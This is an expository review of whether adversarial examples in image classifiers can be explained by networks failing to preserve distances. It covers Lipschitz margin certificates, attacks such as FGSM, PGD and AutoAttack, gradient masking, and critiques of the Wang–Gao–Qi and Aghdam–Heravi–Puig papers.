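# Distance preservation and local isometry as an explanation of adversarial examples

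## What it means for a network to preserve distances

A neural-network image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, computes a score for every class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that its correct label stays the same, yet the classifier's answer changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the first report of the effect in deep networks. Petersen and Zech (2025) note in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that earlier work had found similar failures in simpler learning methods. Szegedy and his colleagues searched for the smallest change that would push a correctly classified image into a wrong class. For every image and network they tried, they found a change that was hard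 to see. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified one set of photographs correctly but labelled every altered copy an ostrich.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that computer-vision researchers had been using the straight-line distance between two images in a network's feature space to approximate how different they look to a person. This approximation is poor if two images that nobody can tell apart land in different classes. One family of explanations holds that networks are fragile because of this mismatch, that is, because they do not preserve the distances between inputs. On this view, a robust network should be close to an isometry, a distance-preserving map, in a small region around each input. A 2015 theorem makes local isometry a condition for robust learning.

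To preserve distances, a network must not stretch a tiny change in the input into a large change in the output, or shrink a large change into a tiny one. Adversarial examples seem to violate only the first requirement, so the role of the second is less obvious.

### Input balls and norms

The literature mostly uses two norms to measure how much an input has changed. The l2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel. An input ball is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance, called the radius, of a given input under one of these norms.

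The l2 and l-infinity norms can give very different sizes for the same change to a high-dimensional input. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common l-infinity radius is 0.031, about eight of the 256 brightness levels. Changing every number by that amount gives an l2 length of 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.7. Results under one norm therefore become much weaker when converted to the other.

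Goodfellow and his co-authors built their explanation of adversarial examples on this accumulation. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size w, moving every input by only ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε·w·n. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.031, the sum shifts by 9.5. The same effect can occur in a network that is not highly curved, as long as it behaves roughly like a linear map that adds up many small contributions.

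The formal definition in Petersen and Zech includes a ground-truth classifier, which models how a human would label any input. A changed input is adversarial only if it lies within the stated distance of the original, both inputs have the same ground-truth label, and the trained classifier gets the original right and the changed one wrong. For convenience, most experiments skip the second condition and assume that every input in the ball has the same correct label. This assumption is usually safe at small radii.

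### Attacks, and how they can fail

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given radius. Three attacks are common in work on distance preservation.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction of the gradient's sign. It takes one step.
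- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves the result back into the ball if it has left. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.
- AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds, with the same settings for every network. An input counts as robust only if all four fail.

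AutoAttack has become the common way to measure robust accuracy, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models.

The evidence for trusting PGD is partly empirical. Mądry and his co-authors restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But the conjecture concerns attacks with useful gradients, and some defences cause gradient masking, in which the network's gradients are such a poor guide that the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from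 one major conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Of the other two, Mądry's method of training on PGD examples held up better, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031.

Athalye and his co-authors listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the network's insides beats one with full access.
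- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling in the ball turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger radius does not bring more successes.

Each of these signs would be impossible or nearly impossible if the gradient attack were working properly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another sign, a very large gap in success between one-step attacks and stronger ones, which suggests that the gradient at the starting point does not point in a useful direction.

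A defence that shows none of the signs on this list may still not be robust. Athalye and his co-authors warned that the list might miss cases, and two papers describe some. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence based on random noise that shows none of the five signs, yet an attack that averages its gradients over the randomness defeats it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports four defences that pass the same tests although their robustness is overestimated, because one term of the attack's loss dominates and pushes the attack in a poor direction. This matters more than usual for distance-based defences, because a method that alters how a network responds to small input changes also alters the gradients that attacks follow. If an FGSM attack fails, the network may be safer, or its gradients may just be less informative.

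### Stretch factors

The Jacobian of a network at an input is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a very small step v, the output moves by approximately the Jacobian times v. The Jacobian maps a tiny ball of inputs to an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the ball along the ellipsoid's axes. These are the network's local stretch factors. The largest of them over a whole ball of inputs is the local Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm, which is the largest factor by which the network stretches any distance in that ball. The global Lipschitz constant is the same quantity over the whole input space.

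The different notions of distance preservation then come down to different demands on these factors, counting one for each independent input direction.

| Map | What it does to distances in the region | Stretch factors |
|---|---|---|
| Isometry | leaves the distance between every two points unchanged | all equal to 1 |
| Delta-isometry | changes no distance by more than a fixed amount delta | for a linear map on a ball of radius r, all within delta/(2r) of 1; for other maps, no limit at a single point |
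| Bi-Lipschitz map | multiplies every distance by a factor between c and L, where c is above 0 | all between c and L |
| Partial isometry (linear maps only) | preserves lengths in some directions and sends all directions at right angles to them to zero | each either 1 or 0 |

Delta-isometry differs from the other definitions because its tolerance is an absolute amount instead of a proportion. A delta-isometry can map two inputs less than delta apart to the same output. It can also have very steep ripples, as long as they are small. The condition is only restrictive for distances well above delta, so a claim of delta-isometry tells the reader little without a comparison between delta and the radius of the ball.

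If no stretch factor exceeds L anywhere in a ball, then no distance in the ball grows by more than a factor of L. But a lower bound on the stretch factors does not limit how much distances can shrink. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube keeps every stretch factor at 1, since the paper does not stretch, yet it brings opposite edges together. In the same way, a network whose Jacobian is isometric at every point can still bring together inputs that were far apart.

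### Why ten scores cannot preserve three thousand directions

The map that matters most, from pixels to class scores, cannot be a full isometry because it has fewer outputs than inputs. On CIFAR-10, its Jacobian has ten rows, one gradient for each score, and 3,072 columns. At least 3,062 independent directions are therefore perpendicular to all ten gradients. A step in any of these directions changes no score to first order, whereas an isometry would preserve the step's length.

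Shrinking the ball does not let the network preserve distances. If a smooth map preserved distances in any ball, however small, the ratio of output distance to input distance would stay at 1 as the step shrank to zero, so the stretch factor would be 1 in every direction. But at least 3,062 of the network's stretch factors are 0. The network can't be bi-Lipschitz in such a ball either, because that would require every factor to be above some positive constant c.

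Delta-isometry is also not a useful condition on a full ball of images of radius r. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from the surface of a ball into a space of fewer dimensions sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. Those points are 2r apart, so a continuous map from pixels to a smaller number of scores can be a delta-isometry on the ball only if delta is at least 2r. Even a function that gives every image identical scores meets that standard.

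This collapse of so many directions is not a defect, because a classifier has to ignore most of the ways in which an image can vary. It also helps to explain why random noise does so little harm. A random step in 3,072 dimensions has, on average, only 10/3,072 of its squared length in the ten directions that can affect the scores. If those ten have equal stretch factors, the scores typically move about a seventeenth as far as they would under a worst-case step of the same length. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while crafted changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced it to zero. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, describes how the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes,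 lies far from a typical image along random directions but very close along a few special ones.

A distance-preserving classifier therefore has to meet a weaker requirement. One option is to require distance preservation only at a hidden layer with at least as many units as there are pixels, where the counting argument does not apply. Another is to require a partial isometry, which preserves lengths in only a few directions. A third is to preserve distances only between certain pairs of inputs.

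### The margin certificate

A limit on stretching, by contrast, is attainable, and together with the margin it gives a proof of robustness. The margin m is the gap between the logit (the class score before the network turns it into a probability) of the predicted class and the next highest logit. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) show in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that if the logits have Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, no change to the input shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the predicted class.

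Suppose a change of length t in the input moves the vector of logits by a distance s. The margin shrinks most when the leading logit falls and one rival rises by the same amount. Each then shifts by s/√2, so the margin shrinks by 2s/√2, or √2·s. The Lipschitz limit gives s ≤ L·t, so a margin that starts at m is still at least m − √2·L·t after the change, which is positive as long as t is below m/(√2·L).

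Moving a network closer to isometry increases its certified radius only by limiting how much it stretches distances. Suppose a network with two inputs and two scores acts near some image as a linear map with stretch factors 10 and 0.1, and the margin is 2. The certified radius is then 2/(√2 × 10), or about 0.14. Raising the factor of 0.1 to 1, as an isometry would require, doesn't change the radius, and neither does lowering it to 0. Reducing the factor of 10 to 1 while holding the margin at 2 increases the radius tenfold, to about 1.4.

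The certified distance can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because the certificate ignores the direction in which the network stretches its outputs. If the factor of 10 moves the two scores in opposite directions, the true distance is exactly 0.14. If it changes both scores by the same amount, the gap between them stays fixed in that direction, and the true distance is 14. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this underestimate by bounding the difference between two scores instead of the whole vector. This method works for any of the usual norms. It also works when the bound holds only inside a single ball, in which case the guarantee extends to the smaller of the computed distance and the ball's radius.

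Converting from the l2 norm to the l-infinity norm shrinks the radius further. In 3,072 dimensions, an l2 ball of radius 0.14 contains an l-infinity ball of radius at most 0.0026, which is less than one brightness level of an ordinary image.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof shows that no change within the radius alters a correct answer. Unlike robust accuracy, it does not depend on the skill of an attacker, but it does depend on a good bound for L, which is hard to get. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer of AlexNet separately and obtained eight factors between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000, and at that value a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than 0.00001. They noted that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist. Tsuzuku and colleagues later estimated where the slack arises in an ordinary trained network. Their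 computed bound was about 40 times looser than the estimated global Lipschitz constant. The step from the global to the local constant accounted for only a further factor of 1.13, and the step from there to the smallest change that an actual attack needed accounted for 1.82. Most of the slack came from the method of bounding, which is one reason researchers went on to build networks from layers that cannot stretch distances.

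### Stretch counts only relative to the margin

Multiplying all the scores of the example network by 0.01 shrinks every output distance a hundredfold, so the stretch factors become 0.1 and 0.001. The margin also falls from 2 to 0.02, which leaves the certified radius at 0.14. The highest score at every input is still the highest, so the decision boundaries and adversarial examples stay where they were. Szegedy and his co-authors wrote that small Lipschitz bounds guarantee the absence of adversarial examples. This claim is too strong, because the guarantee also requires a margin that is large compared with the bound.

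Multiplying a network's scores by a large number can make the network look more robust than it is. The multiplication pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 until the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. PGD relies on that gradient to find adversarial examples, so it stalls even though the decision boundary has not moved.

The ratio of margin to stretch also helps determine when adversarial examples must exist. Petersen and Zech prove this for two-class ReLU networks, which are linear on each of many small pieces of the input space. At a given input, the ratio is the size of the network's score divided by the length of the score's gradient. If the input is farther than this from the edge of its linear piece and from any input with a different correct label, then an adversarial example exists just beyond that distance.

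This ratio also provides the best argument for preserving distances. A network that shrinks everything satisfies any limit on stretching but has no margin. Tsuzuku and his co-authors noticed an extreme case of this in their own training method, where a constant function becomes the best solution if the required certified radius is very large. With the limit fixed at L, the margin at an input cannot exceed √2·L times the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and a network reaches that value only if it stretches as much as the limit allows in the direction of the boundary. This is a reason to forbid shrinking in the few directions that separate the classes, but not in the thousands of others, so it supports something more like a partial isometry than a full one.

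### Pairs, classes and balls

Claims that a network preserves distances can refer to different sets of points. The weakest claim covers only pairs of training inputs, so it constrains a finite number of distances and doesn't restrict how the network behaves between those inputs. For example, suppose each input is a single number x and the training inputs are whole numbers. The function x + 5·sin(2πx) preserves every distance between training inputs exactly, because the sine is zero at all of them. But its slope at each training input is about 32, and moving a training input by 0.1 moves the output by about 3.

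Requiring a network to preserve distances only within each class leaves out the distance between, say, a cat and a lorry, which is sensible because a classifier should separate them. If the requirement covers every input that a person would call a cat, including slightly altered photographs, then it also covers any small ball that contains only cats. If it covers only the cats in the training set, it has the same gap as the requirement on training pairs. Neither version constrains where one class lies relative to another, so a map could preserve all the distances among cats and all the distances among lorries, yet place one group exactly on top of the other.

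For adversarial examples, what matters is whether the network preserves distances between all points in a ball around an image, including points no camera would produce, because attacks search the whole ball. A network can preserve distances between pairs of photographs almost perfectly and still be defeated by PGD on almost every image. The map from pixels to scores cannot preserve all distances within the ball, because there are far fewer scores than pixels. It can still limit how much distances are stretched and preserve them along a few directions.

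## Comparing the classifier's distances with a human's: Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016

A pixel norm gives the same weight to a change in the background of a handwritten digit as to a change in the pen stroke, while a person reading the digit ignores the background. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) therefore argued that robustness depends on how two distances between inputs, the classifier's and the human labeller's, relate to each other.

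### Two distances on the same images

Wang and colleagues split a classifier into two steps. A function g1 turns the input into a vector of features, and a simple rule c1, often a linear one, picks a class from those features. In a deep network, g1 consists of every layer before the final classification layer. The classifier's distance d1 between two inputs is the distance between their feature vectors.

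They describe the human labeller, or "oracle", in the same way. It extracts features with g2 and decides with c2, and its distance d2 between two inputs is the distance between the features that matter for the decision. They base this on neuroscience research suggesting that the brain re-represents an image in a series of visual areas before making a fairly simple decision. An oracle need not be a person. For example, security researchers can label PDF files as malicious or harmless by opening each one in a virtual machine and recording what it does. This is accurate but slow, so a fast learned classifier is still useful.

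Both distances can be zero for two different inputs, because feature extraction discards information. If neither g1 nor g2 depends on a certain background pixel, changing that pixel leaves the image at distance zero from the original under both measures.

An adversarial example for an input x is then an input x′ that is within a small distance δ2 of x, as measured by the oracle, and has the same oracle label but a different classifier label. Petersen and Zech's textbook definition also uses the true label, but measures closeness with a norm on the pixels. Neither definition covers the opposite error, in which the true label changes but the classifier's label does not.

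### Strong robustness and the four theorems

In the paper, a classifier is strongly robust if, with probability above 1 − η for a small constant η, it gives the same label to two inputs that share an oracle label and are within δ2 of each other by the oracle's distance measure.

The theorems use two ideas from topology, which studies closeness without measuring distance. The topology of a distance is its collection of open sets, which are the unions of its open balls. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them that is continuous in both directions. One topology on a set is finer than another if it contains all of the other's open sets.

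The theorems also refer to continuity "almost everywhere", which means that for almost every input, the classifier's answer stays the same within some distance of that input, measured by d1. Linear classifiers have this property because the only exceptions are inputs exactly on the decision boundary. For classifiers without it, the paper uses what can be called the boundary probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives two inputs different labels, given that they are close under both distances and share an oracle label.

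| Classifier continuous almost everywhere? | Relation between the two distances | Further condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The two feature spaces are topologically equivalent | None | Strongly robust |
| Not required | The two feature spaces are topologically equivalent | Boundary probability below η | Strongly robust |
| Yes | The classifier's topology on the inputs is finer than the oracle's | None | Strongly robust if and only if this relation holds |
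| No | The classifier's topology on the inputs is finer than the oracle's | Boundary probability below η | Strongly robust |

The main theorem is an if-and-only-if statement. Its proof starts from the condition that any two inputs within δ2 of each other for the oracle are also within some δ1 of each other for the classifier. Continuity then implies that the classifier gives them the same label, so the oracle's near neighbours can't be adversarial examples. For the converse, if the condition fails, some pair is close for the oracle but far apart for the classifier, and Wang, Gao and Qi conclude that the classifier must label the two inputs differently.

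That last step is wrong. Continuity requires inputs close together to get the same label, but it also allows inputs far apart to share a label. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no adversarial examples, however far apart its features are. Wang and colleagues themselves mention this constant classifier as a trivial case of strong robustness. The condition is therefore not necessary.

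The proof of the other direction also has a gap. Continuity gives each input its own safe distance, which shrinks to zero near the decision boundary. But the proof treats δ1 as a single constant that works for almost all inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the boundary is at 0.5, and δ1 is 0.1. About 5% of the pairs closer than 0.1 then lie on opposite sides of the boundary, but the proof requires this share to be zero.

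The paper also uses "finer" in two opposite senses. Its appendix gives the usual definition, under which a finer topology separates more inputs. But under the inequality in the main text, inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier, which makes the classifier's topology coarser in the usual sense. The inequality is the version that fits the argument, because an attacker can exploit a classifier that separates inputs the oracle treats as identical.

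### How one unnecessary feature can ruin robustness

The paper's best-known conclusion is that a classifier that extracts even one feature the oracle does not need is not strongly robust, however accurate it is. This conclusion assumes that both distances are norms and that the classifier's feature space also contains all the oracle's features.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b, and a person, the oracle, labels it by the sign of a alone. In the data, a is always 1 or −1, and b is always 0.1 or −0.1 with the same sign as a. A classifier that computes the score a + 20b and answers with its sign gets every input in the data right. The input (1, 0.1) has a score of 3. If an attacker lowers b to −0.06, the score falls to −0.2 and the classifier's answer changes. The person sees no difference because a is the same, so the oracle's distance between the two inputs is zero.

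An earlier attack had evaded two PDF malware detectors every time. Wang and colleagues blame the detectors' use of superficial features, such as whether the file has a long comment section, that have nothing to do with whether it is malicious. They also suggest that different networks learn many of the same unnecessary features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

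The size of the effect depends on how much weight the classifier gives the extra feature. If the score is a + b instead, the attacker must lower b by more than 1.1 to change the answer for the same input. Within a Euclidean ball of radius 0.2 around the input, this classifier makes no mistakes, while the one with the score a + 20b does. If the classifier extracts b but gives it a weight of zero, no change to b can fool it. The paper's result is the same for all three classifiers, because they have the same two-dimensional feature space.

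According to the paper, a classifier that uses only some of the oracle's features, and no others, is strongly robust but can't be accurate. Only a classifier that uses exactly the oracle's features can be both.

### What topology leaves out

All norms on a finite-dimensional space produce the same topology. Wang and colleagues also conclude from this that "norm doesn't matter", meaning that a classifier that shares the oracle's feature space is strongly robust whichever norms the two use.

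In the example with two numbers, suppose the person also notices b. The oracle's distance is now the ordinary Euclidean distance in a and b, but the oracle still labels inputs by the sign of a. The classifier and the oracle then have the same features, so by the result, the classifier with the score a + 20b is strongly robust. Yet the attacker can still alter the classifier's answer by changing b from 0.1 to −0.06, which moves the input by only 0.16 for the oracle and leaves the true label the same.

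Multiplying the feature b by 1,000 would not change the topology either. The balls become a thousand times thinner in one direction, but every open set stays open. Topology describes what happens as distances shrink towards zero, whereas adversarial robustness is about a fixed radius, so the framework doesn't distinguish a stretch factor of 1 from one of 1,000. Even the choice between the l2 and l-infinity norms matters at a fixed radius.

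Replacing the topological condition with a numerical bound can repair the argument. Suppose the classifier's distance d1 between any two inputs is at most L times the oracle's distance. Then every input within oracle distance δ2 of x is within classifier distance L·δ2 of x. If the classifier's decision boundary is farther than L·δ2 from x under d1, no adversarial example exists within oracle distance δ2 of x. The margin certificate uses the same reasoning, with the pixel norm instead of the oracle's distance.

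The repaired version needs only a limit on stretching, and it doesn't support the idea that a network should preserve pixel distances. If a person can't see any difference between an image and its neighbours in a small ball, the oracle's distances in that ball are all close to zero. A network that copied those distances would map the whole ball to almost a single point, whereas an isometry would keep the points as far apart as they were in pixel space.

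The part of the framework that holds up is therefore its choice of distance measure. Whether a change is small enough to ignore depends on the task and on the person or process that defines the right answer, and a pixel norm is a stand-in for that judgement. But nobody has a formula for the oracle's distance on images, so the bound L cannot be computed, and Wang and colleagues went back to the l-infinity norm in their experiments.

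### Training advice and experiments

Wang, Gao and Qi recommend training the feature extractor so that an image and a slightly changed copy have nearly the same features. Their own method, Siamese training, feeds an image and a randomly perturbed copy through two copies of the network with shared weights, and penalises the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors. The penalty discourages stretching distances but not shrinking them, so a network that gave every image the same features would have zero penalty. They also suggest removing features that change quickly under attack, or merging feature values that are equivalent for the task.

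In their first experiments, Wang and colleagues compared random changes to images with changes made by FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. A residual network classified 94.3% of unchanged CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Random changes of ten brightness levels to every pixel left its accuracy the same, but FGSM changes of the same size reduced it to 29.6%. They attribute this difference to the few directions in which the network stretches pixel distances most.

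The gap also reveals a weakness in the definition of strong robustness, which uses the probability that a pair of inputs gets the same label. The paper does not specify how to draw the pair. If the changed input is a random neighbour of the original, this residual network looks almost perfectly robust. But an attacker doesn't choose at random, so the definition has to cover every input in the ball to match the threat.

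They then compared Siamese training with stability training on a VGG network, an older convolutional design. Stability training is an earlier method that penalises changes in the network's output probabilities under random noise.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM | Original network | Stability training | Siamese training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.95% | 93.81% | 93.96% |
| 5 brightness levels | 37.67% | 36.33% | 81.21% |
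| 8 brightness levels | 26.23% | 25.11% | 73.21% |
| 10 brightness levels | 20.92% | 20.25% | 65.98% |

The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence of robustness because FGSM was the only attack. Training on PGD examples reached only 47% at about eight brightness levels when Athalye and his co-authors tested it. This method trains only on random noise and appears to do far better without losing ordinary accuracy, which is reason to suspect gradient masking. An iterated attack such as PGD would have been a much better test.

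The benefit nearly disappeared on MNIST, where Siamese training raised accuracy at ten brightness levels from 91.53% to 92.76%. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, reached 95.57%. The CIFAR-10 comparison did not include adversarial training. Wang and colleagues said it did not yet work on networks with batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training.

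The paper also proposes a measure of robustness that accounts for what topology misses. It is the average oracle distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, capped at δ2. With the l-infinity norm as a proxy for the oracle distance, Siamese training raised this average on CIFAR-10 from 4.98 to 8.93 brightness levels. The estimate relies on FGSM to find the nearest adversarial example, so it is too high whenever the attack misses a closer one.

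Wang, Gao and Qi (2017) presented *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Samples* as a workshop poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Do robust networks see images as people do?

If matching the oracle's distances makes a classifier robust, networks whose features resemble human or primate vision should be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this pattern in 118 image networks. They took each network's scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score. This library compares networks with recordings from primate visual areas and with human behaviour, and also includes ordinary vision tasks. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at l-infinity radii of a quarter, a half and one brightness level.

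Average similarity to neural recordings was only weakly linked to robust accuracy, explaining at most 13% of its variation. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest radius and had no statistically significant link to robust accuracy at the other two radii. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, particularly those involving texture and shape. One of these tests whether a network classifies by shape when an image combines the outline of one object with the texture of another.

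Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven networks built to imitate the first stage of visual processing in the brain, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They attributed this to altered or masked gradients and suggested that earlier reports of these networks' robustness may have been too favourable.

Some of the neural scores come close to comparing d1 with d2, since they measure whether images that are far apart in the network are also far apart in the brain recordings. But they cover only a fixed set of images, not the small balls that attackers search.

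In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks that are already robust agree with people. They used four adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers' accuracies were between 42% and 62% under AutoAttack with perturbations of about four brightness levels. For each pair of classifiers, an optimiser adjusted the inputs of an image generator until the two classifiers confidently gave different answers. Sixty people each chose between the two answers for a selection of the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

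Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The average for the four classifiers had to be close to 50%, because a person who agrees with one classifier of a pair disagrees with the other. The individual scores could have differed, but no classifier did clearly better than the others, even on images where all ten people agreed.

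Comparing people with 17 other robust classifiers is fairer, because these were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a classifier's accuracy under a PGD attack and its agreement with people.

These results count against the idea that a robust network must share human categories in general, but they don't refute the narrower condition that changes too small for a person to notice should barely move the network's features. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only in small balls around natural images. Their generated images could lie outside those balls. They also cite several earlier studies in which adversarial training brought networks closer to biological vision.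 In some of these, images optimised to change an adversarially trained network's response also changed what people reported seeing.

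## Measuring distance distortion near an image: Aghdam, Heravi and Puig, 2017

*Explaining Adversarial Examples by Local Properties of Convolutional Neural Networks* measures how six networks change distances near an image. Aghdam, Heravi and Puig made slightly changed copies of the image and compared the distances among them before and after each network processed them. They reported that the networks scramble the distances among the copies but usually pull the copies closer to the original. Both results are less informative than they sound because of the paper's choice of copies and units.

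### A hundred noisy copies of each image

Four of the networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and a residual network) were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other two to recognise German traffic signs. For each network, Aghdam and colleagues picked 300 images that it classified correctly with more than 99% confidence, and made 100 noisy copies of each image at each of several radii up to 20. To make a copy, they drew a random number between −1 and 1 for every pixel value, rescaled the resulting vector so that its length equalled the radius, and added it to the image.

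The paper calls all of these copies adversarial examples, although the noise is random and a copy need not change the network's answer.

Aghdam and colleagues first tested whether copies at the same distance from the original get the same class score, a property they call isotropy. At the smallest radius the scores hardly varied. By radius 10, most of the networks gave very different scores to copies that were equally far from the original. Aghdam and colleagues argue that a network needs isotropy to tolerate small changes, but isotropy is a stricter condition than robustness. If a score falls from 0.99 to 0.8 in one direction and stays the same in another, the network is not isotropic, but it still predicts the same class in both directions.

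### The Mantel score

The main experiment compares distances between the copies in pixel space with distances between their feature vectors, taken from the layer just before classification. In AlexNet, the layers up to that point turn 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers into 4,096. A set of 100 copies gives 4,950 pairs, each with a pixel distance and a feature distance. The Mantel score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. A score of 1 means the feature distances are an increasing linear function of the pixel distances, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relation between them.

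All six networks scored between −0.1 and 0.1. Aghdam and colleagues concluded that the networks greatly change the "topology" of the points even very close to an image. They use "topology" to mean the pattern of relative distances, such as which point is nearest to which, not the open sets that Wang, Gao and Qi meant. They attribute the change to the affine map in each layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. Even one such map can alter relative distances, and a deep network applies many in a row.

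The meaning of a score depends on whether it was based on copies at a single radius. The paper implies that it was by describing copies generated "in specific radii", but does not state it outright. The scores also suggest a single radius. Two copies at radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, and two at radius 20 are about 28 apart. If a score had mixed all the radii, any network whose features move farther under stronger noise would have scored well above 0.1.

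### Why equal-length noise gives a low score

At a single radius, the copies are all almost exactly the same distance apart. A short calculation, which Aghdam and colleagues did not make, shows how much this matters.

Two random perturbations in a space of d dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. If both have length r, the distance between the two perturbed images is r·√(2 − 2·cosine), which is close to r·√2·(1 − cosine/2). The distances therefore have a relative spread of about 1/(2√d), or 0.0011 for AlexNet's 196,608 inputs. The Mantel score tests whether the network reproduces these differences in distance of about one part in a thousand.

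A random projection is a useful comparison. It multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, scaled so that lengths come out right on average, and it is a standard way to reduce the number of dimensions while keeping distances roughly intact. A projection to 4,096 dimensions changes each distance by a random error of about 1/√(2 × 4,096), or 0.011. That is only about one per cent, but it is ten times the spread of the distances themselves. The expected correlation is

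0.0011 / √(0.0011² + 0.011²) ≈ 0.1.

A map that preserves every distance among the copies to within about one per cent would therefore score at the top of the range Aghdam and colleagues observed.

Lower scores are not much stronger evidence of serious distortion. Suppose a map responds equally to 100 directions in pixel space and not at all to the rest. It would typically change the distances among the copies by about 7%, and its expected score would be 0.016. With 4,950 pairs, chance produces correlations of about 0.014, so this score would be hard to tell from zero. The networks may have scrambled the distances near each image, but this experiment can't distinguish that from an error of a few per cent. Points at varied distances from one another would have made a much better test.

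### Ratios below one

The second measurement compares each noisy copy with the original image. As a local version of the Lipschitz constant, Aghdam and colleagues took the distance between the features of the two images and divided it by the length of the noise. Most of the ratios were below 1. They concluded that the networks generally contract distances near an image, even though the global Lipschitz constant may be above 1, and that global non-linearity may therefore be a poor explanation of adversarial examples.

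The threshold of 1 has little meaning here because the scale of the ratios is arbitrary. Before computing the ratios, Aghdam and colleagues rescaled the inputs and the features, using the smallest and largest values of each across thousands of images. If the pixels ranged over 255 units and the features over 510, a network that kept every raw distance unchanged would get a ratio of 0.5. A small ratio also doesn't show that a network is safe unless there is a margin to compare it with.

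Using random noise is a more serious problem. Suppose a map from AlexNet's input space preserves lengths in every direction except one, which it stretches 50 times. A random step has on average only 1/196,608 of its squared length in that direction, so the map lengthens a typical step by about 0.6%. A hundred random samples would almost certainly miss the stretched direction, but an attacker who finds it can take a step that the map lengthens 50 times.

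Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove the general form of this point. The ratio for a single changed image in a ball can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant of that ball. A high ratio is therefore evidence that the network is unstable near the image, but a low one is not evidence of stability. They accordingly select the training images with the highest ratios and run PGD only on those. Selecting 20–30% of each batch this way, they report robust accuracy comparable to or better than other adversarial training methods achieve.

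They also prove that confidence does not guarantee stability. For any margin at a point and any steepness of change nearby, some classifier has both. So choosing images with over 99% confidence does not by itself mean that small ratios can be trusted there. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that trained networks often behave like this.

### What random weights do to distances

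The random projection in the calculation above closely resembles a layer of an untrained network. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, worked out in what sense such networks preserve distances. They assumed that the data occupy a low-dimensional set, as photographs are often thought to do within the space of all possible images.

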